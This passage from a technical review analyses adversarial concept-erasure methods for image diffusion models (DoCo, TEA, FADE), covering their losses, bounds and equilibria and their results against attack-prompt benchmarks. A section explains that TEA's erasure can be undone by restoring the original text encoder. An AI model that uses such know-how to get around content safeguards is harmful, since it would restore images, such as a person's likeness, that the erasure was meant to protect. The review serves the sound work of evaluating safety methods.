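This version would also have a much stronger equilibrium. Suppose that even the best possible classifier can do no better than chance at any noise level. Then, starting from noisy neutral latents at step $t$, one denoising step produces the same distribution with the concept prompt as with the neutral prompt. Generation starts from random noise whichever prompt the user types, so the two distributions match after the first step, and then after each later step until the picture is finished. This assumes that the noisy latents used in training resemble those that the edited model passes through when it generates neutral pictures.

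Small differences could still add up. If each of 50 steps changed the probability of some outcome by up to 0.01, the total change could be as large as 0.5. Classifier-free guidance makes this worse, because it multiplies the difference between the two prompts' noise predictions by the guidance weight, often 7.5 in Stable Diffusion. The denoising step Wu and colleagues describe does not include guidance.

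Anyone who wants to use DoCo should check the code linked in the paper to see which pictures the training starts from. If the code follows the paper's formula, the classifier's accuracy is not a useful signal for when to stop training, but if the code follows the text, the accuracy at least tests what the prompt changes.

### Gradient surgery

To protect the model's other abilities, DoCo uses the ordinary noise-prediction loss on neutral prompts. Most methods would add such a loss to the erasure loss. Wu and colleagues use it only to correct the direction of the erasure update, a technique known as gradient surgery. Let $G_u$ be the gradient of the erasure loss and $G_r$ the gradient of the retention loss. The gradient that the optimiser receives is

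$$G = \begin{cases} G_u & \text{if } G_u \cdot G_r \ge 0, \\[4pt] G_u - \lambda\,\dfrac{G_u \cdot G_r}{\|G_r\|^2}\,G_r & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with $\lambda = 1$ by default. If the two gradients agree, or are at right angles, the erasure gradient stays as it is. If they conflict, the formula removes the part of $G_u$ that would increase the retention loss.

As an example, take a model with only two weights, and let $G_u = (3, 1)$ and $G_r = (-2, 2)$. Their dot product is $-6 + 2 = -4$, so they conflict. The squared length of $G_r$ is 8, which gives

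$$G = (3, 1) + \tfrac{4}{8}(-2, 2) = (2, 2).$$

Training moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ against the gradient, and each loss changes by approximately $-\eta$ times the dot product of its own gradient with the one in use:

| Gradient in use | Change in erasure loss | Change in retention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure only, (3, 1) | −10η | +4η |
| Sum of both, (1, 3) | −6η | −4η |
| After surgery, (2, 2) | −8η | 0 |

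In this example, surgery keeps 80% of the progress on erasure and leaves the retention loss unchanged. Unlike the sum, however, it never uses $G_r$ to repair damage. The zero in the last row is an approximation that holds for small steps and for the pictures in the current batch. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, would generally make the update no longer exactly perpendicular to $G_r$. The retention loss covers only the neutral prompt, so erasing Grumpy Cat this way directly protects cats in general but protects Mickey Mouse only indirectly.

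Wu and colleagues compared surgery with adding a retention loss when they erased Snoopy. CLIP still recognised Snoopy in 35.8% of pictures after surgery and 60.3% with the added loss. Pictures of Mickey and SpongeBob also stayed closer to the originals with surgery, with FIDs of 33.2 and 30.4 instead of 47.5 and 45.6. The result presumably depends on the weight of the added loss, since a lower weight would interfere less with erasure.

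### Characters, artists and celebrities

Wu and colleagues compared DoCo with ESD, Concept Ablation and SPM, which erases concepts with small add-on modules. For each concept, they generated ten pictures from each of 80 prompt templates. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognised each character after they had erased Snoopy, and each artist after they had erased Van Gogh. Low values are better for Snoopy and Van Gogh, and high values for the others.

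| Method | Snoopy (erased) | Mickey | SpongeBob | Van Gogh (erased) | Picasso | Rembrandt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 93.0 | 93.3 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ESD | 38.6 | 31.7 | 39.2 | 33.6 | 88.7 | 79.0 |
| Concept Ablation | 74.9 | 83.4 | 86.4 | 41.3 | 97.3 | 96.5 |
| SPM | 40.3 | 92.1 | 81.0 | 42.2 | 100.0 | 97.9 |
| DoCo | 35.8 | 89.2 | 87.2 | 31.1 | 100.0 | 98.1 |

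CLIP, like FADE's object classifier, always assigns one of its labels, even when none fits, so the 35.8% for Snoopy may include pictures that no longer show him. These figures are not comparable with FADE's residual rates because the two classifiers differ.

DoCo has the lowest figure for both erased concepts and does much less harm to the other characters than ESD, but other methods do better on some measures. After Wu and colleagues erased Van Gogh, DoCo's Picasso pictures differed from the originals more than SPM's did, with an FID of 65.4 compared with 35.4. When they erased Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob together, CLIP still recognised SpongeBob in 31.7% of DoCo's pictures, compared with 23.1% for SPM and 12.3% for ESD.

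The paper does not ablate the classifier. The closest available comparison is between Concept Ablation and the version of DoCo with a retention loss, since both protect the neutral concept with an extra loss and differ mainly in how they erase. CLIP recognised Snoopy in 74.9% of pictures after Concept Ablation and 60.3% after this version of DoCo. Replacing the retention loss with surgery lowered the rate to 35.8%. This rough comparison suggests that surgery contributed more than the classifier, though Concept Ablation and DoCo may also differ in other training settings.

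The results for celebrities are closest to Jane Doe's case, but they are hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues measured the distance between each generated face and the average of the person's real photographs. Erasing Cristiano Ronaldo raised his distance from 0.75 to 0.89, the same as with SPM. But erasing LeBron James instead lowered Ronaldo's distance from 0.75 to 0.65, which means Ronaldo's generated faces became more like his photographs. Given this unexplained change of 0.10, the intended change of 0.14 is weak evidence that the erasure worked. The paper doesn't report how often a face-recognition system would still identify either man.

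The abstract also mentions experiments on offensive concepts, but the AAAI version contains no results for them.

### "Starry Night" and "Husky"

The most interesting claim about DoCo is that it also affects related prompts it was not trained on. Wu and colleagues prompted the model with "Starry Night" after erasing "Van Gogh", and with "Husky" after erasing "dog". In the sample pictures they show, DoCo removes the concept both times, while the earlier methods do not. But they give no success rates, and a few pictures can't show how often DoCo succeeds. The abstract's claim that DoCo outperforms earlier methods on such prompts rests on these examples. A few hundred pictures for each of several dog breeds would have tested it properly.

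It is also unclear why erasure should spread to huskies but not to Mickey Mouse. Wu and colleagues chose Mickey for the Snoopy experiment because CLIP places the two names close together, and they count it as a success when the model can still generate Mickey after Snoopy is erased. DoCo's loss doesn't specify which related concepts should be erased, so how far the erasure spreads depends on how the model happens to represent them.

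Snoopy, the artists and the celebrities are all proper nouns, which may make them easier to erase. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) benchmarked eleven methods, not including DoCo, and found that most could erase proper nouns but often had difficulty with common nouns such as "cat" and "dog". In DoCo's main comparisons, "dog" appears only in the sample pictures.

Later figures for DoCo on a common noun are available only second-hand, from Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results. It lists DoCo's scores on a benchmark called IGMU. On what is presumably the rate of successful forgetting, DoCo scores 84.6% for Van Gogh, 74.0% for sexual and other unsafe content, and only 29.8% for churches, which ESD also struggled to erase. Under adversarial prompts, the attack success rates are 63.3% for Van Gogh, 90.6% for churches and 98.4% for unsafe content. The site does not explain how the benchmark's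 developers trained DoCo or chose the attacks, so these numbers are weak evidence, but they fit the pattern in *Erasing with Precision*. They do not support the idea that matching distributions makes erasure hold up on prompts outside the training set.

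## A classifier on the text encoder's output: TEA

TEA (Text Encoder Alignment) applies the classifier earlier than DoCo does, before image generation begins. The classifier receives the vectors that the text encoder produces from a prompt. Farashah and colleagues, mostly at Mila and McGill University in Montreal, train only the encoder and freeze the rest of the model, which they call the generative backbone. The gradient therefore does not pass through a denoising step, and there is no starting picture in which the classifier could detect the concept.

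They chose the encoder partly because earlier research had found that concepts are more localised there than in the denoising network, where they are spread over many layers. Every written prompt also has to pass through the encoder.

### The three losses

For each token (a word or word fragment) at position $t$, the encoder outputs a vector $h_t$. The classifier $D$ is a two-layer network that looks at one such vector at a time and estimates the probability that it came from a concept prompt. A mask $m_t$ equals 1 for real tokens and 0 for the padding that fills up short prompts. With $c$ marking the concept prompt and $n$ the neutral one, the classifier's loss is

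$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\frac{\sum_t m_t^c \log D(h_t^c)}{\sum_t m_t^c} - \frac{\sum_t m_t^n \log(1 - D(h_t^n))}{\sum_t m_t^n}.$$

The encoder has an adversarial loss, which is FADE's removal loss averaged over tokens, and a preservation loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = -\frac{\sum_t m_t^c \log(1 - D(h_t^c))}{\sum_t m_t^c}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{pres} = \frac{\sum_t m_t^n \left(1 - \cos(h_t^n, \bar h_t^n)\right)}{\sum_t m_t^n}.$$

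Here $\bar h_t^n$ is the original encoder's vector for the same token, and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The encoder minimises $\lambda_{adv}\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_{pres}\mathcal{L}_{pres}$, and its updates alternate with the classifier's. Both prompts pass through the current encoder at every step, because training worked poorly when the neutral vectors stayed fixed. Neutral prompts don't appear in the adversarial loss, so making their vectors resemble those of concept prompts doesn't reduce it, whereas it would reduce SCORE's loss.

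Take the pair "a nude woman in a forest" and "a woman in a forest". Suppose that partway through training the classifier gives these invented scores:

| | a | nude | woman | in | a | forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept prompt | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Neutral prompt | 0.50 | – | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The concept half of the classifier's loss, averaged over six tokens, is 0.24. The neutral half, averaged over five, is 0.28, for a total of 0.52. The encoder's adversarial loss is 1.85, with the largest contribution from "nude" ($-\ln 0.05 = 3.0$). If the neutral vectors have an average cosine of 0.98 with the originals, the preservation loss is 0.02. With the weights that Farashah and colleagues use for Stable Diffusion 1.4, $\lambda_{adv} = 0.5$ and $\lambda_{pres} = 1$, the encoder's total loss is 0.95. Once the classifier outputs 0.5 for every token,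 the adversarial loss falls to 0.69.

### Why "forest" counts as a concept token

The word "forest" can be labelled a concept token in one prompt and a neutral token in the other because the encoder's self-attention layers mix information between positions, so the vector for "forest" also reflects the words around it. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) describes the same mixing in the prompt "An image of Church" and calls the information from neighbouring tokens weak. In CLIP's text encoder, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the first "a" has the same vector in both prompts and the classifier has to give it the same score. In T5, the other type of encoder that newer models use, information flows in both directions.

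Farashah and colleagues tested how much this matters by marking the words that carry the concept by hand and applying the adversarial loss only to those. The success rate of one set of attack prompts rose from 1.2% to 28.3%. The frozen backbone can evidently use the information in neighbouring tokens, even though that information may be weak.

Padding vectors can also carry the concept, because padding comes after the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 normally pads every prompt to 77 positions and passes all of them to the denoising network, but the mask excludes the padding from the losses. Training on the real tokens probably changes the padding vectors too, since the same encoder weights produce the vectors at every position, but the losses don't ensure it.

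Unlike methods that map a concept onto a chosen replacement, TEA only has to move the vectors for "nude woman in a forest" to somewhere among those of neutral prompts in general, because its classifier never compares a concept prompt with its own neutral partner. Most neutral prompts in the original training set mention clothes or some other covering. When Farashah and colleagues replaced them with prompts that just leave out the concept word, average attack success rose only from 1.1% to 2.5%. They attribute the increase to ambiguous prompts such as "a woman taking a bath".

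### A bound on the concept risk

Farashah and colleagues derive an upper limit on how often the edited model still draws the concept. It relies on the H-divergence, a measure of how well a given family of classifiers can distinguish two distributions. Let $D^c$ and $D^n$ be the distributions of encoder outputs for concept prompts and neutral prompts, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be a family of yes/no classifiers. Then

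$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(D^n, D^c) = 2 \sup_{\eta \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \Pr_{z \sim D^n}[\eta(z) = 1] - \Pr_{z \sim D^c}[\eta(z) = 1] \right|.$$

Each classifier $\eta$ labels some share of the outputs from each distribution as positive. The H-divergence is twice the largest gap between the two shares for any classifier in the family, so it lies between 0 and 2. The factor of 2 is a convention that *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) omits. If the family contains every possible classifier, half the H-divergence is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. A smaller family can miss differences between the distributions. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014), an early paper on the technique that TEA adopts, notes that the divergence depends on the family's capacity.

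The bound, Proposition 1 in the TEA paper, is

$$R_c(M) \le R_n(M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}}(D^n, D^c),$$

where $R_c$ and $R_n$ are the edited model's concept risks on concept prompts and neutral prompts.

The proof holds the starting noise fixed. Because the backbone is frozen, the encoder output $z$ then determines whether the picture shows the concept. We can therefore define a classifier $h^\star$ that returns "yes" when the backbone would draw the concept from $z$. It labels a share $R_c$ of the concept prompts and a share $R_n$ of the neutral ones "yes". If $h^\star$ belongs to $\mathcal{H}$, the difference between these shares cannot exceed the largest such difference for any classifier in $\mathcal{H}$, which is half the H-divergence.

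In practice the starting noise is random, so the same $z$ may produce the concept in some pictures and not in others. Let $r(z)$ be the probability that it does. For any threshold $s$ between 0 and 1, the test $r(z) > s$ is a yes/no classifier. The average of $r$ equals the probability that $r(z) > s$, averaged over all thresholds. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains all of these classifiers, then for every $s$ the probability that $r(z) > s$ differs between the two distributions by at most half the H-divergence. The average risk therefore differs by at most the same amount.

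Suppose the edited model draws the concept for 0.5% of neutral prompts. If the best classifier in the family labels 53% of concept outputs and 49% of neutral outputs as the concept, the model draws the concept for at most 4.5% of concept prompts. If those rates are 90% and 10%, the limit is 80.5%, which is hardly useful.

The condition on $\mathcal{H}$ is very demanding because evaluating $h^\star$ requires running the whole denoising process and then inspecting the picture. TEA's classifier is far simpler and scores one token at a time. In a toy example, every prompt has two tokens, each encoded as 0 or 1. Concept prompts produce (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability, and neutral prompts produce (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability. Each token is 1 half the time for both kinds of prompt, so a classifier that scores single tokens can do no better than chance. But if the backbone draws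 the concept whenever the two values match, it draws it for every concept prompt. The H-divergence for single-token classifiers would then be zero while the concept risk was 100%.

The bound also covers only prompts from the distributions that define $D^c$ and $D^n$. Prompts designed to get around the erasure come from a different distribution, so the erasure has to be tested against them experimentally.

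### Sixteen updates and three sets of attack prompts

For explicit content, Farashah and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.3 Instant, write 50 concept prompts and five neutral prompts for each, making 250 pairs. They trained for two passes over these pairs in batches of 32, or about 16 updates, which takes about 5 seconds on one A100 GPU for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They report training times of 0.7 hours for ESD and 15 hours for AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder on adversarial prompts. DES, another method that edits the encoder, takes 90 seconds.

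The tests use prompts from MMA, Ring-A-Bell and P4D, three tools for attacking image models. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with FID and CLIP scores from 1,000 ordinary captions. GLoCE adds small modules that switch on only when they detect the concept.

| Method | Average | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.58 | 93.20 | 98.13 | 86.40 | 31.51 | – |
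| ESD | 32.62 | 45.60 | 26.17 | 26.10 | 30.61 | 44.58 |
| GLoCE | 3.10 | 3.80 | 0.00 | 5.51 | 30.21 | 46.24 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.38 | 2.10 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 29.22 | 47.52 |
| DES | 1.18 | 1.50 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 30.55 | 46.79 |
| TEA | 1.14 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 2.21 | 30.65 | 46.50 |

TEA is far more robust than ESD here, but its lead over DES is negligible. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 1,000, 107 and 272 prompts. If those are the sizes, 18 of the 1,379 attacks succeeded against TEA, 19 against DES and 25 against AdvUnlearn. Changing TEA's loss weights makes a bigger difference than its lead over DES. With $\lambda_{adv} = 1$ and $\lambda_{pres} = 0.5$, TEA's average attack success rate falls to 0.41%, but FID worsens to 52.65. With $\lambda_{adv} = 0.5$ and $\lambda_{pres} = 2$, the average rises to 4.96% and FID improves to 42.63.

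The side effects seem moderate. The CLIP score drops by 0.86 points, less than with AdvUnlearn and about the same as with ESD and DES. Farashah and colleagues give no FID for the unedited model, so we can only use FID to compare the methods with each other.

TEA also did well on the 4,703 user prompts used to test ESD and ANT, most of which were not written as attacks. The detector found eight exposed body parts in TEA's pictures, a reduction of more than 99%. Detections of male nudity fell about as much as those of female nudity, although most of the training prompts describe women.

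TEA's advantage is much clearer on Stable Diffusion 3.5-large, a newer model with three text encoders. Farashah and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each encoder. TEA reduced the average success rate from 43% to 7%, compared with about 25% for both DES and SAFREE, a method that adjusts the prompt's representation during generation. TEA had the lowest CLIP score of the three, 31.10, down from 32.25 for the unedited model.

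They also tried three white-box attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, in which the attacker uses the model's weights and gradients to search for a prompt that makes it generate the erased concept. All three attacks succeeded less often against TEA than against any of the other methods.

### How much separability remains

To check whether the encoder really hides the concept, Farashah and colleagues measured the Proxy A-Distance (PAD), a standard estimate of the H-divergence. Ganin and colleagues explain the idea: computing the divergence exactly is often hard, but one can train a new classifier to tell the two kinds of sample apart and measure its error $\varepsilon$ on examples it hasn't seen. The estimate is

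$$\text{PAD} = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon).$$

With equal numbers of both kinds, a classifier whose "yes" rates differ by a gap $g$ has an error of $\varepsilon = (1 - g)/2$. The gap is therefore $1 - 2\varepsilon$, and doubling it gives the PAD formula. An error of 50% gives a PAD of 0, an error of 25% gives 1, and perfect separation gives 2.

For each encoder layer, Farashah and colleagues averaged each prompt's token vectors into one vector. They trained a linear classifier on half the prompts, tested it on the other half, and repeated this for ten random splits. With the original encoder, concept prompts and neutral prompts were highly separable at every layer. TEA lowered the PAD at every layer, and by more than DES did.

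As a control, they repeated the test with concept prompts and unrelated captions, and the PAD stayed near its maximum of 2 even after training. They conclude that TEA removes the specific difference between concept and neutral prompts without making all prompts look alike. This is a sensible reading, since "a woman in a garden" should still be easy to distinguish from a caption about a bus. The choice of neutral prompts therefore matters for the bound. With unrelated captions, half the divergence would be close to 1, and the bound would allow almost any concept risk.

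Farashah and colleagues report only that separability decreased, and a lower PAD does not guarantee a low concept risk, even for the matched prompts. Even if neutral prompts never produced the concept, the H-divergence would have to be at most 0.02 for the bound to limit the concept risk to 1%. A PAD that low means an error of at least 49.5%, and a few hundred test prompts are too few to measure the error that precisely.

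The PAD can also be lower than the divergence that the bound requires, because it uses a linear classifier on averaged vectors. In the two-token example, concept prompts average 0 or 1 and neutral prompts average 0.5. A single threshold can pick out half of the concept prompts without misclassifying any neutral prompts, so the error is 25% and the PAD is 1, while the true divergence is 2.

TEA's training set has five times as many neutral prompts as concept prompts, which also complicates repeating the measurement. A classifier that always answered "neutral" would be wrong on only a sixth of the set, giving a PAD of 1.33 even though it couldn't tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The two groups should therefore be the same size.

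### Artists and celebrities

For artistic styles, Farashah and colleagues used LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look, to compare each edited model's pictures with the original model's. They wanted a large distance for the erased artist and a small one for other artists. After TEA erased Van Gogh, these distances were 0.40 and 0.18, and the difference of 0.22 was the largest of any method. After it erased Kelly McKernan, the distances were 0.38 and 0.22. That difference of 0.16 was smaller than UCE's and DES's, and well below GLoCE's 0.34. However, a large distance doesn't show that the style was erased, because pictures can change a lot without losing it.

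The celebrity experiments are more informative for a case like Jane Doe's. Farashah and colleagues erased one, five or ten people at once, with a separate classifier for each, and checked that 100 others stayed recognisable. They also checked whether the pictures still contained a face, because a recognition system can't identify anyone in a picture without one. The detector found a face in at least 96.8% of the pictures of erased people after TEA, but in only 66% to 74% after ESD, so part of ESD's apparent success came from not drawing a face.

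GLoCE had a slightly better overall score than TEA on ordinary prompts, but it was much easier to attack. With ten celebrities erased, a white-box attack called UnlearnDiff brought back the person in 19 of 50 pictures with GLoCE, 46 with ESD and two with TEA. AdvUnlearn and DES each had three, too close to TEA's two to rank the three methods, though both retained fewer of the other celebrities than TEA did. The test erased ten people, far fewer than the 100 that Li and colleagues erased with ANT.

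### The same encoder in another model

Two of the three text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.5-large have the same architecture as the two in FLUX.1-dev, a model from a different developer. Farashah and colleagues loaded the edited encoders into FLUX without further training. Average attack success fell from 66.9% to 24.8%, compared with 32.1% for DES.

Many of the pictures still flagged came from Ring-A-Bell, where the rate was 48.1%. Among examples of the flagged pictures, they found clothed people whose shoulders or midriffs had triggered the detector. They then checked the same pictures with LlavaGuard, a model trained to assess image safety. It rated 16.5% of the Ring-A-Bell pictures as unsafe, down from 46.8% before erasure, and less than 1% of the pictures from each of the other two sets. The detector had also overcounted unsafe pictures from the unedited model. On MMA, it flagged 67.9%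 of FLUX's pictures, while LlavaGuard rated only 11.5% as unsafe. Even by LlavaGuard's ratings, the transferred encoders work less well on Ring-A-Bell than TEA does on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the detector flagged nothing.

### What a frozen backbone leaves in place

TEA's encoders are easy to move between models because TEA does not change the weights that generate the image. This is also its main weakness, since the model can still generate the concept. If the backbone receives the vectors that the original encoder produced for "a photo of Jane Doe", it will generate the same likeness as before. TEA only makes it harder for a written prompt to produce those vectors.

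The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a public CLIP model. Anyone with the edited model's files can put the original encoder back and recover the original image model exactly, without any training. A user who can pass vectors directly to the denoising network doesn't need the encoder.

Farashah and colleagues did not test attacks of this kind. Their white-box attackers can read the weights but can change only the prompt. In an appendix, they exclude attacks that modify the weights from the paper's scope, including relearning attacks, which fine-tune the edited model on a small amount of data to bring the concept back. They leave resistance to such fine-tuning for future work. Replacing the encoder is easier than fine-tuning it, and making the edited encoder harder to fine-tune would not prevent someone from replacing it.

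For the company in the Jane Doe example, the choice therefore depends on how it distributes the model. If it runs the model on its own servers and accepts only written prompts, users cannot replace the encoder, so TEA's results on attack prompts are the relevant evidence. If it publishes the weights and used a standard encoder, users can undo the erasure by replacing one file.

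## What equilibrium of the game would mean

FADE, SCORE, DoCo and TEA give the classifier different inputs, but all aim for a model whose outputs don't let even the best possible classifier tell whether they came from a concept prompt or a neutral one. Such a model would produce the same distribution of outputs for both types of prompt. This is a strong and precise property, but it isn't the same as the concept being gone from the model.

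### The best classifier and the value of the game

Let $p_1$ be the distribution of pictures from concept prompts and $p_0$ the distribution from neutral prompts, and suppose that the two types of prompt are equally common. The classifier tries to maximise

$$V(D) = \mathbb{E}_{p_1}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\log(1 - D(x))],$$

which is its cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed. A single picture $x$ contributes $p_1(x)\log D(x) + p_0(x)\log(1 - D(x))$ to this total. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives the best possible classifier:

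$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_1(x)}{p_1(x) + p_0(x)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that $x$ came from a concept prompt. If concept prompts produce a picture three times as often as neutral prompts do, the best classifier outputs 0.75 for it.

The next step is to substitute $D^*$ into $V$. Let $m = (p_1 + p_0)/2$ be the distribution of pictures from an equal mixture of both prompt types. Then $D^* = p_1/2m$ and $1 - D^* = p_0/2m$, so

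$$V(D^*) = -\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p_1 \| m) + \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \| m).$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \mathbb{E}_p[\log(p/q)]$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much $p$ differs from $q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only if $p = q$. The average of the two divergences in the formula is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD. The value of the game against the best classifier is therefore $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_1, p_0)$, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed for generated and real images.

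Concept erasure needs one more step, which connects this value to the information in a picture. The mutual information $I(C;X)$ is the average divergence between the distribution of pictures for a known prompt type and the distribution for the mixture:

$$I(C;X) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|m) = \mathrm{JSD}(p_1, p_0).$$

So $V(D^*) = -\log 4 + 2\,I(C;X)$. The image model is trained to minimize this value. The minimum, $-\log 4 \approx -1.39$, occurs only when $I(C;X) = 0$, which means $p_1 = p_0$ and the best classifier outputs 0.5 for every picture.

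The derivation assumes that the classifier can be any function. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) likewise links the game to the Jensen–Shannon divergence by taking the maximum over an unrestricted class of classifiers. The maximum over a smaller class is the same or lower.

### One concept before and after training

Suppose the concept is visible in 95% of pictures from concept prompts and 3% of pictures from neutral prompts, and the pictures don't otherwise differ. Training then lowers the 95% to 10% and leaves the 3% unchanged.

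Before training, the concept is visible in 95% of outputs for concept prompts and 3% of outputs for neutral prompts. No other event differs more in probability between the two types of prompt, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92. The best classifier predicts "concept prompt" whenever the concept is visible. It is right for 95% of concept prompts and 97% of neutral prompts, or 96% overall. In general, the best accuracy is $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$.

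To compute the mutual information in bits, let $H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ be the uncertainty about an event with probability $q$. The concept is visible in 49% of all pictures, so before training

$$I(C;X) = H(0.49) - \tfrac12\,[H(0.95) + H(0.03)] = 1.00 - 0.24 = 0.76 \text{ bits}.$$

The same calculations give the other columns of the table. The last two rows use natural logarithms.

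| | Before training | After training | At equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept visible, concept prompts | 95% | 10% | 3% |
| Concept visible, neutral prompts | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Total variation distance | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Best possible accuracy | 96% | 53.5% | 50% |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.76 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Best classifier's output when the concept is visible | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
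| Value of the game | −0.33 | −1.37 | −1.39 |
| FADE's removal loss | 3.31 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the difference when differences are small, so it falls much faster than total variation and can make an erasure look more complete than it is. At 0.015 bits, the concept still appears in one picture out of ten, more than three times as often as under neutral prompts. If the concept is Jane Doe, someone who asks for her ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one picture of her.

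### FADE's one-sided loss

FADE's generator doesn't minimise $V$, since its removal loss, $-\mathbb{E}_{p_1}[\log(1 - D(x))]$, covers only the pictures from concept prompts. In Theorem 5.1 of the FADE paper, Fu and colleagues nevertheless claim that the best value of this loss against an ideal classifier is $\log 2$, and that a model that reaches it has $I(C;X) = 0$. Their proof sketch relies mainly on the classifier's two-sided loss, so it doesn't directly show where the removal loss has its minimum.

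A short calculation fills the gap. Since $1 - D^* = p_0/(p_1 + p_0)$, the removal loss against the best classifier is

$$\mathcal{L}_{rem} = \mathbb{E}_{p_1}\!\left[\log\left(1 + \frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)\right] = \log 2 + \mathrm{KL}(p_1\|p_0) - \mathrm{KL}(p_1\|m).$$

Because $m$ is the equal mixture of $p_1$ and $p_0$ and the divergence is convex, $\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|m)$ is at most half of $\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|p_0)$. The loss is therefore at least $\log 2 + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|p_0)$. It equals $\log 2$ only if $p_1 = p_0$, so the theorem's main claim is correct.

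The implication for erasure depends on whether $p_0$ stays fixed. The same weights produce pictures from concept prompts and neutral prompts, so an update that changes the former can also change the latter. The loss reaches $\log 2$ whenever the two distributions are equal, even if both have changed. $p_0$ must stay fixed for the minimum to require that concept prompts produce what neutral prompts produced before training.

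*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) analyses a generator loss of the same form. Applied to FADE, its result implies that an update against the best classifier follows the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|p_0) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_1, p_0)$, with $p_0$ fixed. This expression simplifies to $2\,\mathrm{KL}(m\|p_0)$, which is zero only when $p_1$ and $p_0$ match, even though the second term alone would push them apart.

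The same analysis found that this kind of loss strongly penalises pictures unlike the target but hardly penalises a lack of variety. For example, if even 1% of the pictures from concept prompts are of a kind that neutral prompts never produce, the removal loss against the best classifier is infinite. If concept prompts instead produce only half of the kinds of picture that neutral prompts produce, each twice as often, the loss is just $\log 3 = 1.10$, compared with a minimum of 0.69. FADE might therefore draw the same few anonymous women whenever a prompt names Jane Doe. The pictures would then not be independent of the concept, but this would probably be acceptable to her because they would not show her.

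### Independence without absence

At equilibrium, every event is equally likely under both types of prompt, including the concept being visible. Fu and colleagues argue that a well-chosen neutral prompt almost never produces the concept, so the edited model won't produce it on request either. In the example above, however, the concept would still appear in 3% of pictures. For nudity the rate could be higher, since a neutral prompt such as "a woman taking a bath" may well produce it.

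In an extreme case, the edited model draws Jane Doe in 95% of its pictures whether or not the prompt names her. The total variation distance and the mutual information are both zero, and the best classifier outputs 0.5 for every picture. This result meets the standard of independence perfectly, but the company has made its problem much worse.

Goodfellow and colleagues did not have this problem because one of their two distributions was a fixed collection of real images, which left only one solution. In concept erasure, the same network produces both distributions, so any distribution it can produce for both types of prompt is a solution. In the SCORE paper, Fu and colleagues state that the game's only equilibrium is "full erasure", but they define this as $I(C;X) = 0$, which the model that always draws Jane Doe also satisfies.

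Equilibrium only requires that neither side can improve by changing alone, so the proof has another gap when it treats a classifier with better than 50% accuracy as incompatible with equilibrium. If the image model can't produce every possible distribution, it may reach a point where the classifier still has 60% accuracy and no change to the image model's weights would lower it.

The preservation loss helps select the right solution. If it kept the neutral pictures exactly as they were, $p_1$ could match $p_0$ only by moving to the original neutral distribution. FADE's preservation loss is weaker, because it compares noise predictions during only part of the denoising process. If the share of neutral pictures containing the concept drifted from 3% to 8% during training, 8% of the pictures from each type of prompt would contain the concept at equilibrium.

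### Absence without independence

A lot of information can also remain after the concept is gone. Suppose that Jane Doe is 70 and the neutral prompt is "a photo of a woman". After training, a face-recognition system never identifies her, but 90% of the pictures from prompts with her name show a woman with grey hair, compared with 15% of the neutral pictures. Hair colour alone gives a total variation distance of at least 0.75, a best accuracy of at least 87.5% and at least 0.46 bits of mutual information. A developer who looked only at these figures would conclude that the erasure had failed.

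The adversarial loss would keep changing the pictures until the grey hair was gone too. A neutral prompt such as "a photo of a 70-year-old woman with grey hair" would prevent this, because the model could keep her age and hair colour and still reach independence. But a neutral prompt can also be too close to the concept. If it described her face in enough detail, the neutral pictures might resemble her, and the model would keep that resemblance at equilibrium.

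Independence also requires only that the pictures from all concept prompts, taken together, have the same distribution as those from all neutral prompts. Suppose half the prompts of each type ask for a garden and half for a beach. The edited model could put an anonymous woman on a beach when the prompt is "Jane Doe in a garden", and in a garden when the prompt is "Jane Doe on a beach". Both sets of pictures would still contain equal numbers of gardens and beaches. A classifier that receives only the picture couldn't detect the swap, and the preservation loss, which covers only neutral prompts, wouldn't prevent it. A classifier that also received the rest of the prompt could detect it.

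### The comparison with demographic parity

In both papers, Fu and colleagues compare independence with demographic parity, a fairness criterion that requires a decision, such as whether to interview a job applicant, to have the same distribution in every protected group. In the FADE paper, the prompt label $C$ corresponds to the group and the picture to the decision.

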